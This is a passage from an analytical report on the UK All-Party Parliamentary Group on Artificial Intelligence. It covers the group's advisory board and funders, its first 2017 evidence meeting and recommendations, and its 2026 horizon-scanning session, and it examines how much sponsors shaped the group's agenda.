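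There is no known public list of the board's members in 2017. King's College London named several of its staff and students as "part of" the group, but did not mention the board. The report on the first evidence meeting includes written submissions from ten people, whom it calls "expert advisors", and some of them may have been board members. One of the ten, Charles Kerrigan of the law firm Olswang, wrote like an insider, suggesting that "we may want to ask for evidence" on criminal justice and welfare at a later session. He probably sat on the board then, and certainly does now, for CMS, the firm that absorbed Olswang.

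Neither APPG AI nor its secretariat is known to have published the criteria for selecting board members, their term of office or the name of whoever chooses them. In September 2017 the group invited anyone interested in joining the board to email the secretariat, using the same address as people who wanted to give evidence or attend. By 2023 the group reserved board seats for partner organisations, and the secretariat's website now asks "industry partners" to express their interest.

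Advisory board seats belong to organisations more than to individuals. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board* names James Marshall, director of its Centre for Machine Intelligence, as the university's representative, with four colleagues as supporting delegates. The University of Surrey and the software company IFS each changed their representative between October 2025 and June 2026 and kept their seat. Sheffield's headline makes a strong claim for an advisory role in an informal group.

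The June 2026 brochure lists 20 board members under four headings. The table compares them with the organisations that paid for the secretariat, using the most recent list available, which is in the Register entry for the year beginning 21 October 2024.

| Sector | Seats | Named as payers in 2024–25 | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and technology | 9 | BT, Capgemini, Cognizant, Favom, Santander, Uptitude | IFS, Meta, Wazoku |
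| Legal, advisory and professional services | 4 | CMS, Deloitte, WindWorkX | OC&C Strategy Consultants |
| Academia and research | 4 | Brunel, Queen Mary | Sheffield, Surrey |
| Governance and standards | 3 | British Standards Institution (BSI), Centre for the Governance of AI | Future of Life Institute |

Organisations on the list of payers hold 13 of the 20 seats. The holders of the other seven all joined the board after that list was drawn up, so the real overlap may be larger.

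Big Innovation Centre says it wants the board to represent "all sectors", including defence and utilities. Companies hold about two-thirds of the seats, but none is a defence company, and the board has no trade union or consumer group. Of the 24 organisations listed on the secretariat's website in October 2025, eight had gone by June 2026, including Duolingo, the law firm Osborne Clarke and Innovate UK. Innovate UK's departure left the board without a government body.

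### The first evidence meeting, step by step

The group now plans the themes of its evidence meetings far ahead. Its June 2026 brochure already has questions for a session on economic inequality in November 2027. The Advisory Board helps to set the topics, but outsiders can rarely see how an idea becomes a session. One exception is the entry for a May 2027 session on human autonomy, which still contains what looks like the original pitch to the organisers, including the claim that no existing meeting covers the subject, "making this a uniquely fresh and necessary addition".

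The first meeting, on 20 March 2017, was about what "artificial intelligence" means. The Advisory Board met at 5.30 pm, and the evidence meeting followed an hour later in a House of Commons committee room. APPG AI counted 113 participants, including officers, other parliamentarians, secretariat staff and expert advisers, but did not say how many were MPs or peers.

Stephen Metcalfe opened the meeting, and five speakers gave evidence:

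- **Michael Wooldridge**, head of computer science at Oxford, distinguished "strong" AI, which would match human intelligence, from "weak" AI, which automates one specific task. He said that most successes so far were weak AI, and warned of unemployment, loss of privacy, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms.
- **Jon Andrews**, of the accountancy and consulting firm PwC, wanted to demystify AI, build public trust in it and narrow the gap between men and women in the field.
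- **Alex Housley**, founder of the start-up Seldon, asked for easier visas for AI specialists and a place for AI in the curriculum.
- **David Ferguson**, of the power company EDF Energy, described how AI might predict equipment failures in power stations and help customers to control their heating.
- **Ankur Modi**, chief executive of the start-up StatusToday, asked the government to work with companies on an "innovation-first mind-set" that still respected privacy.

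In the questions that followed, an audience member asked where the speakers would invest £1 billion, and they chose finance for economic impact and health for social value. Lord Clement-Jones asked what it meant to say Britain was in the lead, and Wooldridge pointed to companies such as DeepMind.

The secretariat then wrote the report. Its rapporteur, Niki Iliadis, was a researcher at Big Innovation Centre. The report summarises the discussion, includes the ten written submissions and ends with a table of recommendations. Five submissions came from the speakers, and the others came from Kerrigan, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the start-up founder Rodolfo Rosini, Dave Raggett of the web standards body W3C, and Kevin Bailey of the defence company BAE Systems.

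A summary like this can make a discussion look more settled than it was. According to the report, participants agreed to concentrate on weak AI. But Rosini's submission advised the group to ignore the distinction and plan for future technology rather than for the limits of current technology. The report includes the submission, but the text around it does not mention the disagreement. Rosini's advice now looks sound, since by 2026 the group was asking how to govern AI agents and increasingly general systems.

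### Speakers from supporting organisations

Three of the five speakers came from organisations that the group thanked as supporters: Oxford's computer science department, PwC and EDF Energy. Housley had a looser connection, because Seldon had taken part in a start-up programme with Barclays, another supporter. Kerrigan's firm was also a supporter, so four of the ten people who submitted written evidence came from supporting organisations. The report gives each contributor's employer and lists the supporters at the end, so readers have to compare the two to see the connection.

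Supporters had most of the places on the first panel, which gave them good access to the MPs and peers who were about to spend a year examining AI. A seat on a panel also helps a company look like an authority, whatever the group later recommends. But some of the overlap between supporters and speakers may be innocent. Anyone looking for a speaker on the meaning of AI might have asked Oxford's head of computer science, and a new group with few contacts would naturally start with the organisations it already knew.

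Access does not by itself show influence, and there is little sign in the recommendations that supporters got what they wanted. The first recommendation is to "demystify AI", as Andrews had asked, but the group had already made that its mission for the evening. Housley, whose company was not a supporter, asked for AI in the curriculum, and this became a recommendation. So did investment in AI for security, which Raggett had urged. Ferguson's talk led to no recommendation on energy, and there was none on regulating financial services, one of Kerrigan's two subjects. There is no public evidence that a draft changed after a supporter objected or that the officers took a position against their own inclination, either of which would be stronger evidence of influence.

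Supporters were not a majority on every panel. At the fifth meeting, on 11 September 2017, six of the eight speakers worked at universities or research institutes, according to APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017). None of them came from an organisation on the group's list of supporters. Two of them, Miles Brundage and Sandra Wachter, worked at Oxford, but outside the computer science department. Krishna Sood of Microsoft also spoke, more than two years before the Register first listed Microsoft as a payer.

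### The first year's figures and findings

The group reported holding 15 events by December 2017: seven evidence meetings, four Advisory Board meetings, two dinners and two receptions. It put the total number of participants at 1,309, or about 87 per event, "based on RSVPs". The total therefore counts people who said they would attend, whether or not they did, and presumably counts anyone who booked for several events once for each.

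The group reported that it had engaged 45 MPs, seven members of the Lords and five parliamentary researchers, but did not define engagement. The same document lists seven officers from the Lords. If these are the same seven people, the group engaged no peers beyond its own officers in its first year. The figure for MPs is more impressive, since at most four of the 45 were officers, although an MP might have been counted for attending a single reception.

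The main recommendation in the year's findings is to appoint a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government policy. The minister would cover data, infrastructure, skills, innovation and entrepreneurship, trade, and accountability. Each of these areas has its own proposals, such as a National Data Charter to define how organisations may use and reuse data.

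Some of these proposals can be traced to the evidence meetings. Housley had wanted AI in the curriculum, and the findings call for it at every level of education. At the September meeting Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, recommended routine audits of algorithms, and the findings propose a system of AI auditing. The report on that meeting also calls for companies to be accountable for "the decisions made by the algorithms that they use". The findings repeat the phrase but apply it to all organisations. The secretariat may have shaped that wording as much as the panel did. The report cites publications from November 2017, so the secretariat was still working on it shortly before the findings came out.

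The main recommendation, a minister for AI, is harder to trace because it is not among the recommendations of the first or fifth meeting. It may have come from one of the other five evidence meetings, the Advisory Board or the officers.

There is also no known independent evidence that the government acted on the recommendation. The findings recommended that the minister coordinate several new bodies, including an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had already announced these bodies, so this document does not show that the group prompted their creation. Viscount Camrose became minister for AI in March 2023, more than five years after the recommendation and only a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which is more likely to have prompted the appointment.

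### The horizon-scanning meeting of 2026

The format had changed little by 26 January 2026, when the group met in the House of Lords to discuss the next wave of AI. There were again five speakers, whom APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) calls "evidence givers":

- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Meta about a month earlier and now chaired a start-up, AMI Labs
- Viv Kendon, a professor of quantum technology at the University of Strathclyde
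- Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge
- Bob De Caux, chief AI officer of IFS
- Mark Taylor, a partner at Osborne Clarke

Two of the five worked for IFS and Osborne Clarke, which both had seats on the Advisory Board in October 2025. Osborne Clarke was also among the payers for 2024–25. LeCun's former employer, Meta, had a seat too. The overlap was smaller than at the first meeting but still considerable. Photographs in the report show six parliamentarians, four of whom held a title in the group, though others may have attended.

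Birgitte Andersen, the secretariat's chief executive, acted as rapporteur, and the group published the report in February. It includes the speakers' talks at length, so readers can compare them with the secretariat's five "immediate priorities" for the UK. Taylor, for example, suggested simpler rules for producing synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real records and can be used to train AI. In this area, the secretariat asked only for clearer rules on intellectual property. De Caux wanted organisations to be responsible for what their AI agents do and to keep records that others can audit, and the priorities include frameworks for both.

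LeCun seems to have had the clearest influence on the report. He told the meeting that future systems would be very different from today's, and that it was dangerous to assume they would just be more powerful versions. The report's first priority includes a similar prediction, stated as fact, that progress will come from AI that can act in the physical and working world and that bigger models will matter less. LeCun has a commercial interest in the question because AMI Labs is developing an alternative to large language models, but neither he nor the company is known to have paid for the group's work.

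The choice of speakers also affected what the group heard about risk. According to the report, most of them saw artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as longer-term concerns. The report also records a warning against letting speculative risks distract from present needs. Nobody on the panel then worked at a company that builds the most advanced language models. Researchers from those companies would probably have disagreed about the timing and about the importance of larger models.
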